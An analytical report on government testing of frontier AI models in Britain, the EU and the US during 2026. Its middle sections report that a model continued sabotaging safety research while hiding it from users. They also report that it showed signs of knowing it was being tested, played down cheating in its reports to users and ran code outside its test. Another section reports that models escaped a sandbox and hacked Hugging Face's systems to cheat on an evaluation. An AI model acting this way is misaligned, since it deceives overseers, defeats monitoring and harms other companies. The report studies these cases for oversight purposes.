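OpenAI had already recognized the danger that Zero Energy revealed. In August it wrote that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in its framework, in the coming Astra model. It gave GPT-6 Astra that rating in September, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), and gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating in November. AISI's results support the rating. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on riskier requests and stricter vetting of people who wanted fuller access, but it had its own reasons for these measures and may not have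 needed AISI's results.

Independent confirmation is still useful because the public would otherwise have only OpenAI's word, and a developer can have commercial reasons to overstate or understate its model's abilities. The British government could also act on the result without OpenAI's help. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warns that progress in frontier AI changes the risks for every organisation, and Zorz reports that the agency urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

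### When several governments test the same model

In November 2024, a group of governments launched an international network of AI safety institutes, which has studied how much a model's test results depend on how each team runs the test. Testers from the United States, Britain and Singapore led its first joint exercise, on Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B, and found that small differences in method and in how each team set up the model could change the results.

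The network ran two more exercises in 2025. In one, institutes tested models in ten languages and compared automatic grading with human grading. The grades sometimes differed, and a literal translation could miss what made a request harmful in a particular culture. The other exercise tested AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. Testers had to read the full record of what an agent did, because they might not be able to tell from the outcome alone whether it had behaved safely or merely failed at the task.

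These exercises were designed to improve testing methods, so they provide little evidence on whether governments catch what developers miss. They do show that a public body checking a developer's score has to know how the developer prompted the model, how much computing power it allowed and how it graded the answers. Differences in method may also explain why AISI found GPT-5.6 Sol clearly better at hacking than GPT-5.5, while a private evaluator, Irregular, found the two about equal or Sol slightly ahead.

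### Models that notice the test

AISI also tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol would sabotage AI safety research while working as a research assistant. It found no confirmed cases of sabotage when the model started a task from scratch. When AISI placed the model in the middle of a task in which sabotage had already begun, the model actively continued the sabotage about 1% of the time. In 76% of those cases, it discussed the sabotage in its private reasoning but did not mention it to the user.

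These low rates are less reassuring because GPT-5.6 Sol showed signs of knowing that it was being evaluated in 3.2% of the first set of samples and 9% of the second. These figures count only the signs that AISI could detect, so the model may have suspected a test more often. Nobody has shown that the model behaved well because it suspected a test, but AISI advised caution about the results, both because of these suspicions and because it had tested only a limited range of situations.

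AISI could look for hidden sabotage only because OpenAI let it read the model's full reasoning. It did not have the same access for GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.4, which makes comparisons with them less reliable. In other tests, AISI set the model impossible goals in machine-learning tasks. The model's reasoning often described its own methods as cheating, but its reports to the user then played them down or left them out. AISI found that monitors that saw only the model's actions were much less reliable than monitors that could also read its reasoning.

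AISI learned from one of its own security alerts that the model had used non-sensitive login details to run code on an outside service during an impossible hacking task. Public testers therefore need secure facilities as well as good test questions, since a model may not stay within the test.

### Short tests, borrowed access and no control group

Time limits may distort tests more as models improve. GPT-6 Astra typically needed almost two days to get through Zero Energy. Testers can run several attempts at once, but they often have to study one attempt before they can improve the next. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but AISI accepts that it might have succeeded with more time, more computing power or different prompts. AISI considers even the Astra models' results a lower bound on their abilities.

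Developers also decide whether a test happens at all. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes one refusal, in September 2026. A public body can test open-weight models without the developer's permission, but if it could test only those, it would see each new danger about half a year late. The AI Security Institute found that the leading open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed frontier models released four to seven months before them.

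It is hard to say how much safer joint testing has made any model, because nobody has released the same model both with and without it. Without the AI Security Institute (AISI), OpenAI would still have looked for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 and might have found some of the same ones later. Few results of joint testing are also public in any detail, although AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems within about two years of its founding and the American centre has done more than 40 evaluations. Developers choose what to include in their system cards. OpenAI published an embarrassing finding about GPT-5.6, which makes that finding more believable, but readers still cannot tell what other developers left out.

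Developers could make the evidence more useful by publishing how much different teams' findings overlap. Suppose AISI finds 10 jailbreaks and the developer finds 12, with six on both lists. AISI has found half of the developer's 12. If it also found half of all the jailbreaks that exist, its 10 would imply a total of about 20. The two teams have found 16 between them, so both have missed about four. Biologists estimate animal populations in much the same way. The true number would probably be higher, because both teams tend to find the easy jailbreaks first. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round, but not how many there were or how many OpenAI already knew about.

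## The United Kingdom and the European Union: skill without legal power, legal power with few staff

AISI has shown that it can find faults in frontier models, but no British law requires developers to give it access to their models. The European Commission's AI Office has had the legal power since August 2026 to demand access to a model and fine a company that refuses, but the unit that would test the model is small. Their records so far give some idea of how far skill can make up for a lack of legal power, and vice versa.

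### How AISI hires and pays its testers

Ordinary civil service rules make it difficult for AISI to compete for staff with the companies whose models it tests. Pay follows fixed bands, and departments normally have to fill posts through fair and open competition.

AISI gets round the pay bands by adding allowances. When it was still called the AI Safety Institute, it advertised for someone to lead its analysis of safeguards. The Stack reported that the basic salary was £54,710 and that an allowance of £50,290 to £80,290 brought the total to £105,000 to £135,000. AISI still pays less than the private sector, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

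The Civil Service Commission, which regulates government hiring, can exempt an appointment from the competition rule under section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act when the needs of the service justify it. AISI and the commission developed a pilot process for using this exemption to hire AI specialists quickly. The commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) calls the pilot a success and reports that other organisations now use the same approach. As a safeguard, the commission publishes the exemptions it approves for senior posts.

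These appointments last for a fixed period. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), AISI's parent department, made three appointments by exception in August 2024 and called that number typical. DSIT's *Response* to questions about them explained that many recent exceptions were short-term technical staff for AISI, with skills the civil service lacked.

Short contracts bring in skill quickly, but they also leave many testers needing another job soon, and the developers are obvious employers. In the same situation, American patent examiners were more generous to firms that might hire them. There is no evidence that AISI's staff have behaved this way, and a team seeking jobs at OpenAI would have been unlikely to break the company's safeguards in every round of testing, as AISI's did.

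AISI's budget is less clear than its pay. Bloomberg has called AISI the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. The November 2026 Budget added £500 million for a package that includes testing frontier AI, on top of £200 million from the previous spending review, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). But the package also pays for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, and the announcement gives no separate figure for AISI.

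Funding and contracts do not protect a public body from reorganisation. After Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, his government decided to disband DSIT and set up a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Computer Weekly reported that Lionel Tarassenko, an independent member of the House of Lords, expected the new department to take twelve months to get going, which he equated to three generations of frontier models. He wanted assurances that AISI would keep its momentum, and the tests it published in the following months suggest that it did.

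### Access that depends on goodwill

The British government has presented AISI's skill as the reason developers give it access. In a House of Lords exchange recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, the government's spokesperson said developers respect AISI very highly and "that is why it has early access". This is plausible, because a developer gets free, expert attacks on its safeguards before criminals try the same thing, and an incompetent tester would offer nothing comparable.

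It also means that AISI has little recourse if a developer stops cooperating. As Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models, and only legislation could give it that power. This weakness was mostly theoretical until September 2026, because the leading developers kept cooperating. AISI then lost access for a reason that had little to do with its skill or the developers' opinion of it.

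### The White House asks developers to wait

The United States had already shown that it could cut off foreign users. In June 2026 it restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively stopped anyone abroad from using them, ITPro reports. According to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), the Commerce Department was worried that users could bypass the models' safeguards. It later lifted the restrictions.

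On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, after leaving AISI out of its pre-release testing for the first time. Only a group of American organisations could use the model, and Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the same week, so it had not lost access to every new American model. The Cabinet Office would say only that AISI continued to collaborate closely with its industry partners, including Anthropic.

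On 22 September, Anthropic then launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Burnham and President Trump met at the United Nations in New York the same day.

Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg on 25 September (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic appeared to have complied so far, and OpenAI declined to comment.

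A senior American official gave Politico two reasons: the companies were American, and reviewing every new frontier model first was already US policy. The White House also wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before sharing the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report. The security argument has some merit, because a model that can find unknown software flaws is dangerous in the wrong hands, and each additional organisation that holds it could leak it.

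But the argument supports a short delay much better than it supports excluding AISI until a model is on sale. Once ordinary customers can use a model, anyone can start looking for flaws with it. AISI can buy access too, but by then it can no longer report a problem before release, and it still cannot test the model with the safeguards removed.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) credits work with developers and the US government but does not name the models. AISI then tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November.

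Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, though the request may have started and ended earlier than reported. The reported reversal came 40 days after the launch of Mythos 5.1. Either period is long compared with the time AISI usually gets before a release.

AISI's staff were as skilled in late September as when they tested GPT-6 Astra, and during those weeks industry had not captured the institute and British ministers were not interfering with its findings. The episode is therefore unusually clear evidence that a capable public body can lose its access while keeping its capacity. It also shows that the "goodwill" AISI depends on is partly the American government's, which a British tester can't earn by testing well.

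A British law requiring access might have helped, because the White House apparently made a request and not a legal order, and a binding duty to Britain would have given a developer a good reason to refuse. But under export restrictions like those of June, a developer would have to break American law, break British law, or stop offering the model in Britain, and the last would probably do it the least harm.

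### The letter to the prime minister

AISI can also exert influence by advising the head of government. Its directors did so in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), dated 29 November. Their main conclusion was that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them, though they said they were still "highly uncertain" about this belief. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be good enough for much more capable systems, according to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026).

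The letter rests partly on AISI's own measurements. AISI had found that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete by itself was doubling every eight months. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the doubling time had fallen below five months by February 2026, and that the strongest models since then had improved faster still. Task length grows about 2.8-fold in a year if it doubles every eight months, and about 5.3-fold if it doubles every five. A government that relied on developers to measure this trend would have had to combine results from different companies' tests, which are rarely comparable.

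The letter also warned that "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement, had come much closer in recent months. The companies hold much of the evidence for that, and AISI sees only what they show it.

Burnham asked AISI to publish the letter and quoted it to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. He announced a new cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and promised to seek an international agreement when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. AISI is to publish proposals for international standards before the group's next meeting, in Miami.

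The letter was only part of the cause. Burnham had called the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the letter's date, and a cyberattack that he believed AI had assisted had just forced his government's work and pensions department to take services offline. But Burnham could turn to officials who had tested the technology themselves, which ministers can seldom do. The letter was published at the prime minister's request, which also shows the limits of AISI's independence. AISI works inside government, and another prime minister might have kept the letter private.

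### Whether Britain should legislate

Burnham asked companies that day to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, but nothing he announced gave AISI the power to demand a model.

Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, complained in the House of Commons that AISI's analysis of models before release had not prevented Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing more than three million sexualised images. According to Westminster Brief, the government cited existing rules on how people use AI, new powers over illegal content from chatbots, and AISI's work alongside "some voluntary requirements". Dodds's example is a fair objection to relying on AISI alone. But AISI could not have stopped the images even if it had found the problem in advance, so the case is stronger evidence of limited powers than of inadequate testing.

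Alex Sobel, another Labour MP, has proposed a far broader bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted. It would ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain and make the government monitor and restrict systems that might lead to it. Few private members' bills like this one become law without the government's support. A domestic ban would also do little about models that companies train in the United States, though monitoring possible precursors would require much the same technical skill that AISI already has.

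The government's own Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend cybersecurity rules to data centres and managed IT providers, and require the organisations it covers to report serious attacks within 24 hours. In October the government said it would consider adding protections against AI risks, including ways to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". A duty to report incidents would give the government better information, but it would not let AISI test a model before something went wrong.

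Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should instead depend less on early access. It could develop Inspect, its free testing software, into a common standard, help the government specify what private testing firms must be able to do, and lead research on verifying claims about AI systems. They note that other countries might be more willing to trust Britain because it is not one of the two AI superpowers. They also warn against spreading AISI's technical staff too thinly. This work would keep AISI useful during another interruption, but it would not replace tests of unreleased models, where AISI's skill has so far done the most good.

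### What the AI Office can demand

EU law already includes much of what British campaigners want. The AI Act's duties for companies that provide general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Commission's main powers are set out in four articles of the Act, and it exercises them through its AI Office.

| Article | What the Commission may do | What its staff need to be able to do |
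|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and other information | Know what to ask for, and notice what is missing |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, with access through a software interface or other means, including source code | Design and run tests, or supervise outside experts who do |
| 93 | Require compliance or safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Show that the problem is serious and that the remedy would reduce it |
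| 101 | Fine the company | Defend the findings in the EU's Court of Justice |

The Commission may evaluate a model if the documents do not settle whether the company has complied, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a danger from the most capable models that could affect the whole EU market. It can order safeguards against such a risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Technical capacity is therefore close to a legal precondition for ordering safeguards, because the Commission could not use that power without producing a convincing evaluation.

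The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) points out that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing an information request. The rules cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters.

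How well such a fine deters a company from hiding a flaw depends on the AI Office's skill, as the earlier calculation about disclosure shows. Suppose the company with a turnover of €10 billion would lose €150 million by admitting a serious flaw and delaying a model. If it expects the full €300 million fine, it gains from hiding the flaw unless the AI Office has more than a 50% chance of catching it. An office as able as the strong tester in that calculation (90%) would easily deter it, but one as weak as the poor tester (30%) would not, because the expected fine would be only €90 million. The Commission might also impose less than the maximum, and with a fine of €200 million, the chance of detection would have to be above 75%.

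Recalling a model would cost a developer far more than most fines, so the threat of a recall could deter concealment even if developers were unlikely to be caught. But companies may doubt that the Commission would take a popular model away from millions of European users over one disputed test.

The AI Act also lets a developer release a model without the AI Office's approval, once the developer believes it has met its obligations. The FAA, by contrast, has to certify a new aircraft before it can carry passengers. The AI Office therefore has to decide which models to examine, and when.

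### The first requests, and a unit of 36

The AI Office's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models singles out four systemic risks: chemical, biological and similar weapons; hacking; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Dividing the staff evenly would give each risk nine people, including managers, to cover every frontier developer that sells in Europe. For comparison, AISI needed five months and an outside security company to build Zero Energy, which tests one kind of hacking.

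Staff numbers alone are a poor measure of capacity, as Gujarat's extra inspections showed, and nine excellent specialists can do a great deal. The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, and the AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations for it. Some of these experts can come from a scientific panel of outside specialists, which can also formally alert the AI Office when it suspects a systemic risk. But the unit's own staff still have to define the work and judge the results, and a developer facing a fine will look for mistakes in both.

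On 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect, the office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models in the EU, so he has a close view of the requests and a commercial interest in companies taking them seriously. He describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. Each new request was titled "Simple request for information", but companies whose models pose systemic risks had to answer additional questions about their duties to evaluate their models, protect them from theft, reduce risks and report serious incidents.

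A written request is a sensible start for a small unit because the company does most of the work. It also creates a record, and a misleading answer can lead to a fine. Judging the answers is harder, because a company's claims can look convincing until someone tests them, as the German banks' risk models and Volkswagen's excuses did. If a developer reports that its safeguards stopped every attack it tried, the AI Office needs to ask someone who knows how to attack a model whether those attacks were any good.

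The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build products on other companies' models. These could be more useful than several extra testers. With a similar channel, the FAA might have learned what Boeing's employees knew about MCAS. But someone at the office still has to recognise which reports are serious.

### OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face

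An incident in July 2026, shortly before the AI Office gained its powers, provides a rough test of both bodies. Two OpenAI models, including its flagship Sol, escaped the secure environment where OpenAI was evaluating them. They used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then hacked into the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets, to cheat on the evaluation. Stan calls it the first documented case of an AI agent escaping a test environment and attacking another company's production systems.

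OpenAI confirmed what had happened and held the best evidence: the record of what the models had done and written in their reasoning, and of how the test environment had failed. Hugging Face could examine the damage to its own systems but could not have learnt from them why the models attacked.

AISI was in a good position to understand the incident. In its own tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, it had caught the model cheating. It had also caught the model running code on an outside service, a much milder version of its behaviour in the July break-in. But the break-in happened during one of OpenAI's own tests. AISI had no legal right to the records and could only ask for them.

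The AI Office was hardly better placed that week. The AI Act already required developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the Office without undue delay. Whether this break-in qualified was open to dispute, because the Act's definition focuses on outcomes such as deaths, serious damage to property and disruption of critical infrastructure. Even if it did qualify, the Commission could not yet fine a company for failing to report, and its power to demand the records did not begin until 2 August.

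If the break-in had happened a month later, the AI Office could have demanded the records and fined OpenAI for withholding them. Its staff would then have had to work out from a long log whether the models had escaped through an ordinary security mistake, which OpenAI could fix in a day, or because of a tendency to break rules that would reappear elsewhere. AISI has people who read such logs regularly, so an AI Office with both the records and AISI's experience would have been better able to tell than either body alone.

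The break-in also exposed a gap in pre-release testing. A developer's most capable models exist inside the company for weeks or months before the public sees them, and they can do damage during that time. But AISI's agreements and the AI Office's powers focus on models that companies offer or are about to offer to users. In October the British government, with help from AISI and the NCSC, began to look at how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. It warned that such an incident could spread faster and more widely than the emergencies governments normally prepare for.

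### Why the two records are hard to compare

By December 2026 AISI had been operating for about three years, while the AI Office had held its main powers for only four months. Competition cases at the Commission often take years, and there is no reason to expect its first AI case to be quick. AISI's published findings are good evidence that a public body can discover a lot without legal power. The AI Office had no comparable record by then, but this is very weak evidence that legal power achieves little without more staff.

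Both bodies also depend on companies that train their best models abroad, but the EU can put more pressure on them by threatening to deny access to a market of about 450 million people. Britain's market is much smaller, so a British law identical to the AI Act would probably be less effective. The EU loses this advantage when a developer does not offer a model in Europe. Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations when it launched, so the AI Office's power to demand access to it was doubtful at best. European law may take longest to reach the models that most worry governments.

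It is also unclear whether the White House would have made the same request about the AI Office. A European legal demand might have led the White House to withdraw its informal request sooner, or to replace it with an export restriction that the developers could not refuse.

The most important difference may be that AISI advises while the AI Office enforces. When OpenAI shared internal material with AISI, the worst likely result was an embarrassing section in a system card. Sharing the same material with the AI Office could lead to a fine. AISI may therefore get better access partly because it has no legal power, just as American nuclear operators spoke more freely to INPO's inspectors than they might have to a regulator. Giving AISI the power to punish developers could make them less open with it, although a power only to demand access would carry less of this risk.

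The AI Office can try to compel companies to provide what AISI obtains by agreement, but a compelled company has little reason to provide more than the request covers. Each time the AI Office's staff draft a request, they will need to know enough about a developer's internal work to ask for the right records, the same problem the FAA had with MCAS.

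## The United States: a small testing body and the White House

The British institute lost access to some models for a few weeks in 2026. The American centre kept testing models that year, but it lost two directors, published much less, and had little say in decisions about models it had tested. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) blames the administration's "susceptibility to outside interests", cuts to agencies, and contradictory views on regulation. There is good evidence that industry influenced some of the year's events, but almost none for others.

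| 2026 | Event | Best reading |
|---|---|---|
| April | The centre's new head goes within days | Political control |
| May | A web page about agreements with developers disappears | Unclear |
| May–June | Trump cancels the signing of an executive order, then signs a weaker version | Industry influence |
| June | White House officials tell the centre to stop publishing assessments | Political control |
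| June | The Commerce Department restricts exports of Anthropic's models | Unclear |
| August | The government shows its testing framework to developers and keeps it from the public | Privileged access for industry, effect unclear |
| September | Developers promise to police themselves | Probably industry influence |
| October–November | The centre's officials begin to answer to the White House | Political control |

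Industry influence here means that companies pushed for a result and got much of it. This is a weaker claim than capture, because companies are sometimes right. Industry influence can also coexist with political control, since Stigler expected industries to get their way through politicians, so it helps to know who asked for each decision as well as who made it.

### A director removed after four days

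In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the centre. Transformer reports that the White House had him removed four days into the job. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realising he had worked for Anthropic.

The Commerce Department's version is milder. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that Burns was still going through the hiring formalities when the department chose Chris Fall instead. Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term.

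Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration at the time. It had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had declared the company a risk to national security.

Hostility to one company explains the decision better than a general concern about conflicts of interest. A government could reasonably hesitate to put a developer's recent employee in charge of testing that developer, but Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, was still the centre's head of AI safety in July. A rival of Anthropic might have welcomed the change, but there is no evidence that one asked for it.

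The next month, the Commerce Department deleted the details of the centre's new agreements from its website, according to Transformer, the only source for the deletion. The department gave no reason. Officials might have wanted secrecy, a company might have complained, or someone might have been tidying the website before the executive order.

### The order that Trump would not sign in May

Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April, could find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software. For a few weeks the administration considered strong measures. According to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, the president's chief economic adviser suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Technology companies and other parts of the White House objected.

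The White House planned to hold a signing ceremony for a less demanding order on 21 May, with chief executives present, but cancelled it at the last minute. According to Newsday, Trump told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) attributes the cancellation to industry complaints about overregulation. CSIS mentions both the executives' opposition and the concerns of Trump and his advisers.

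Trump signed a revised order on 2 June without a ceremony. The main difference from a leaked draft was that the government would get a model up to 30 days early instead of 90.

This is the year's best evidence of industry influence because there are versions of the text from before and after the companies objected, but it falls short of proving capture. Both versions were voluntary, so a developer could decline to give either 90 days or 30. Thirty days is also longer than AISI usually gets. It is long enough to run existing tests many times, but not to build a new one like Zero Energy, which took five months. CSIS thinks the change was probably a compromise between officials worried about security and others who sympathised with the industry.

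### How Executive Order 14409 works

The order's full text is in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Most of it concerns the defence of government and other important computer systems. Section 3 deals with new AI models and sets up the following process:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests of how well a model can hack.
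2. The director of the NSA, the government's electronic intelligence agency, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets that threshold.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

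Trusted partners are organisations that get a model before the general public so that they can use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. If a developer planned to give a new model to a group of banks on 1 October, the government could have it from 1 September, and ordinary customers might get it considerably later than the banks.

Every step that involves a developer is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or any other requirement to obtain permission. It does not specify what should happen if the government finds something alarming during the 30 days. Officials could share the finding, ask for a delay or use another legal power, but the order gives them no new way to stop a release.

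The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists other gaps. The order has no public definition of a covered frontier model and provides no new money. It could miss dangerous models if developers don't take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short. Government systems holding sensitive details about frontier models would also attract hackers.

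The order never names the testing centre. The Commerce Department takes part through the director of NIST, but the NSA director is not required to consult the department about the threshold. The White House chief of staff has a consulting role in designing the process, which CSIS sees as a sign that political judgement counted for more than technical expertise.

But the NSA's staff know a great deal about hacking, probably more than the centre's. The order's weakness is that its benchmark covers only hacking, while the centre also tests for help with biological and chemical weapons. CSIS notes that the leading developers had already agreed to let the centre test their models before release, so the order mostly extends an existing practice to more agencies.

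### One agency as author and judge

In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticised the process for letting the NSA director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. It also objected that the government has published no criteria for choosing trusted partners, so nobody can check whether a company deserved early access or was unfairly denied it. It proposed using federally funded research centres as outside assessors.

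The order is slightly less clear than this criticism implies, because it lets the director set the threshold but leaves "the Federal Government" to decide whether a particular model meets it. The NSA would almost certainly play a leading part in that decision, so the criticism still holds. If the agency sets the threshold too high, few models will be covered and the 30-day period will seldom begin, and outsiders would not know that this had happened.

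Secrecy is useful here, as it is for Scale's chemistry questions. But university engineers caught Volkswagen because anyone could rent a car and look up the legal limit, and nobody outside the government could check a classified benchmark that way. The small group of security-cleared assessors that the federation proposes would keep the questions secret while giving someone else a chance to find errors.

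### The centre stops publishing

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put the order into effect. The centre was to carry on testing and share its results inside government. The instruction came as officials grew more worried that people could use models like Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's report.

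In a letter of 26 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to reconsider and let the centre publish "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026, *CAISI Letter*). He supported the NSA's new role but argued that published findings help other researchers. ABC News reports that by August Congress was asking why the reports had stopped.

Some publication continued. NIST (2026) released the centre's assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 17 July, more than a month after the Journal's report. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's hacking ability as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. NIST also published the centre and AISI's joint assessment of Kimi K3. The centre's home page still listed the GLM-5.2 assessment as news on 24 November, the day NIST issued its draft guidance on measuring uplift. The government was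 evidently still willing to publish guidance and some findings about Chinese models.

There is a reasonable explanation for treating Chinese models differently. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, so a report about it reveals few secrets, whereas a report on an unreleased American model could expose trade secrets or show attackers what will soon be possible. Some of the work takes place in classified settings, but NIST describes the centre's job as leading "unclassified evaluations", so classification alone cannot explain why the public learns so little. Officials could also publish a summary once a model is on sale, as AISI often does.

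White House officials decided what a technical body could publish, which is political control whether or not their reasons were good. Developers may benefit if unflattering results stay private, but there is no sign that they requested the pause, and OpenAI had publicly called for a stronger centre a week earlier.

The harm also differs from that of the suppressed reports in the earlier calculation. If the centre still sends its findings to developers, they can fix the flaws. Silence misleads people less than a false assurance does, unless they assume that the government must have approved any model on the market. But Congress and the public can no longer tell whether developers acted on the findings.

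### Export controls and the people who decided them

Later in June the Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The centre, which is part of the department, seems to have tested the model days before it went offline. But the test results appear to have had little effect on the decision, according to Transformer, which describes a struggle among people close to the president. They included David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders.

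Bessent and Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Wiles had not usually taken part in AI policy, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), but she had listened to Bessent's worries about what Mythos could do to banks. Ryan Baasch, an official at the National Economic Council, pushed for terms more favourable to the industry. The dispute ended within the month. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the restrictions after saying he was satisfied with Anthropic's security plans, according to a Ukrainian report, *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026). The report adds that in July the White House left the centre off the list of agencies in Gold Eagle, a new programme for coordinating fixes for software flaws.

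Capture by Anthropic is unlikely to explain the decision, because it took the company's best models off the market. A competitor could have gained from it. Business leaders had the president's attention, but their names and requests are not public. The reported security concern may have been the only reason.

The restrictions also show that the American government has considerable legal power over frontier models. The centre depends on voluntary agreements, but its parent department could force a developer to withdraw a product within days. Developers presumably consider this when they decide whether to cooperate. In June, the government lacked a reliable link between the officials who had tested the model and those who decided what to do about it.

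Fall resigned as the centre's director the next month, after about three months. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported the resignation on 20 July and quoted a department spokesperson as saying that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would also serve as the centre's acting head. Raman still held both jobs in November. Fall gave no public reason for leaving, so his departure is little evidence of who controlled the centre. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* treats it as part of a wider turnover in the administration's AI staff.

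### A framework that only the companies could read

The executive order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework "with AI developers". On 3 August the White House said it had finished the framework, but it did not disclose the document, the measures to be used or the starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). The framework covers only hacking, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

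The next day, officials reviewed the text with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and others. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) calls the text a "current draft", so the framework may have been less final than the White House had announced. The White House planned to share the details only with selected companies that might take part. Smaller AI companies were unhappy about this, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026).

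A government has to consult developers about a voluntary scheme. It also has good reason to hide test questions and perhaps the exact threshold. But it is much harder to justify hiding the procedure: who does the testing, how long it takes, how a company can dispute a result, and who learns of a dangerous finding. The government knows how to consult more widely, as NIST does on its technical guidance.

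The large developers clearly had access that others lacked, but it is impossible to judge without the drafts whether they used it to weaken the framework. Stigler would expect them to prefer rules that burden their smaller competitors, and a small company cannot prepare for requirements it has not seen. Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy was to include a public interest group in the process, but no such group visibly took part in this one.

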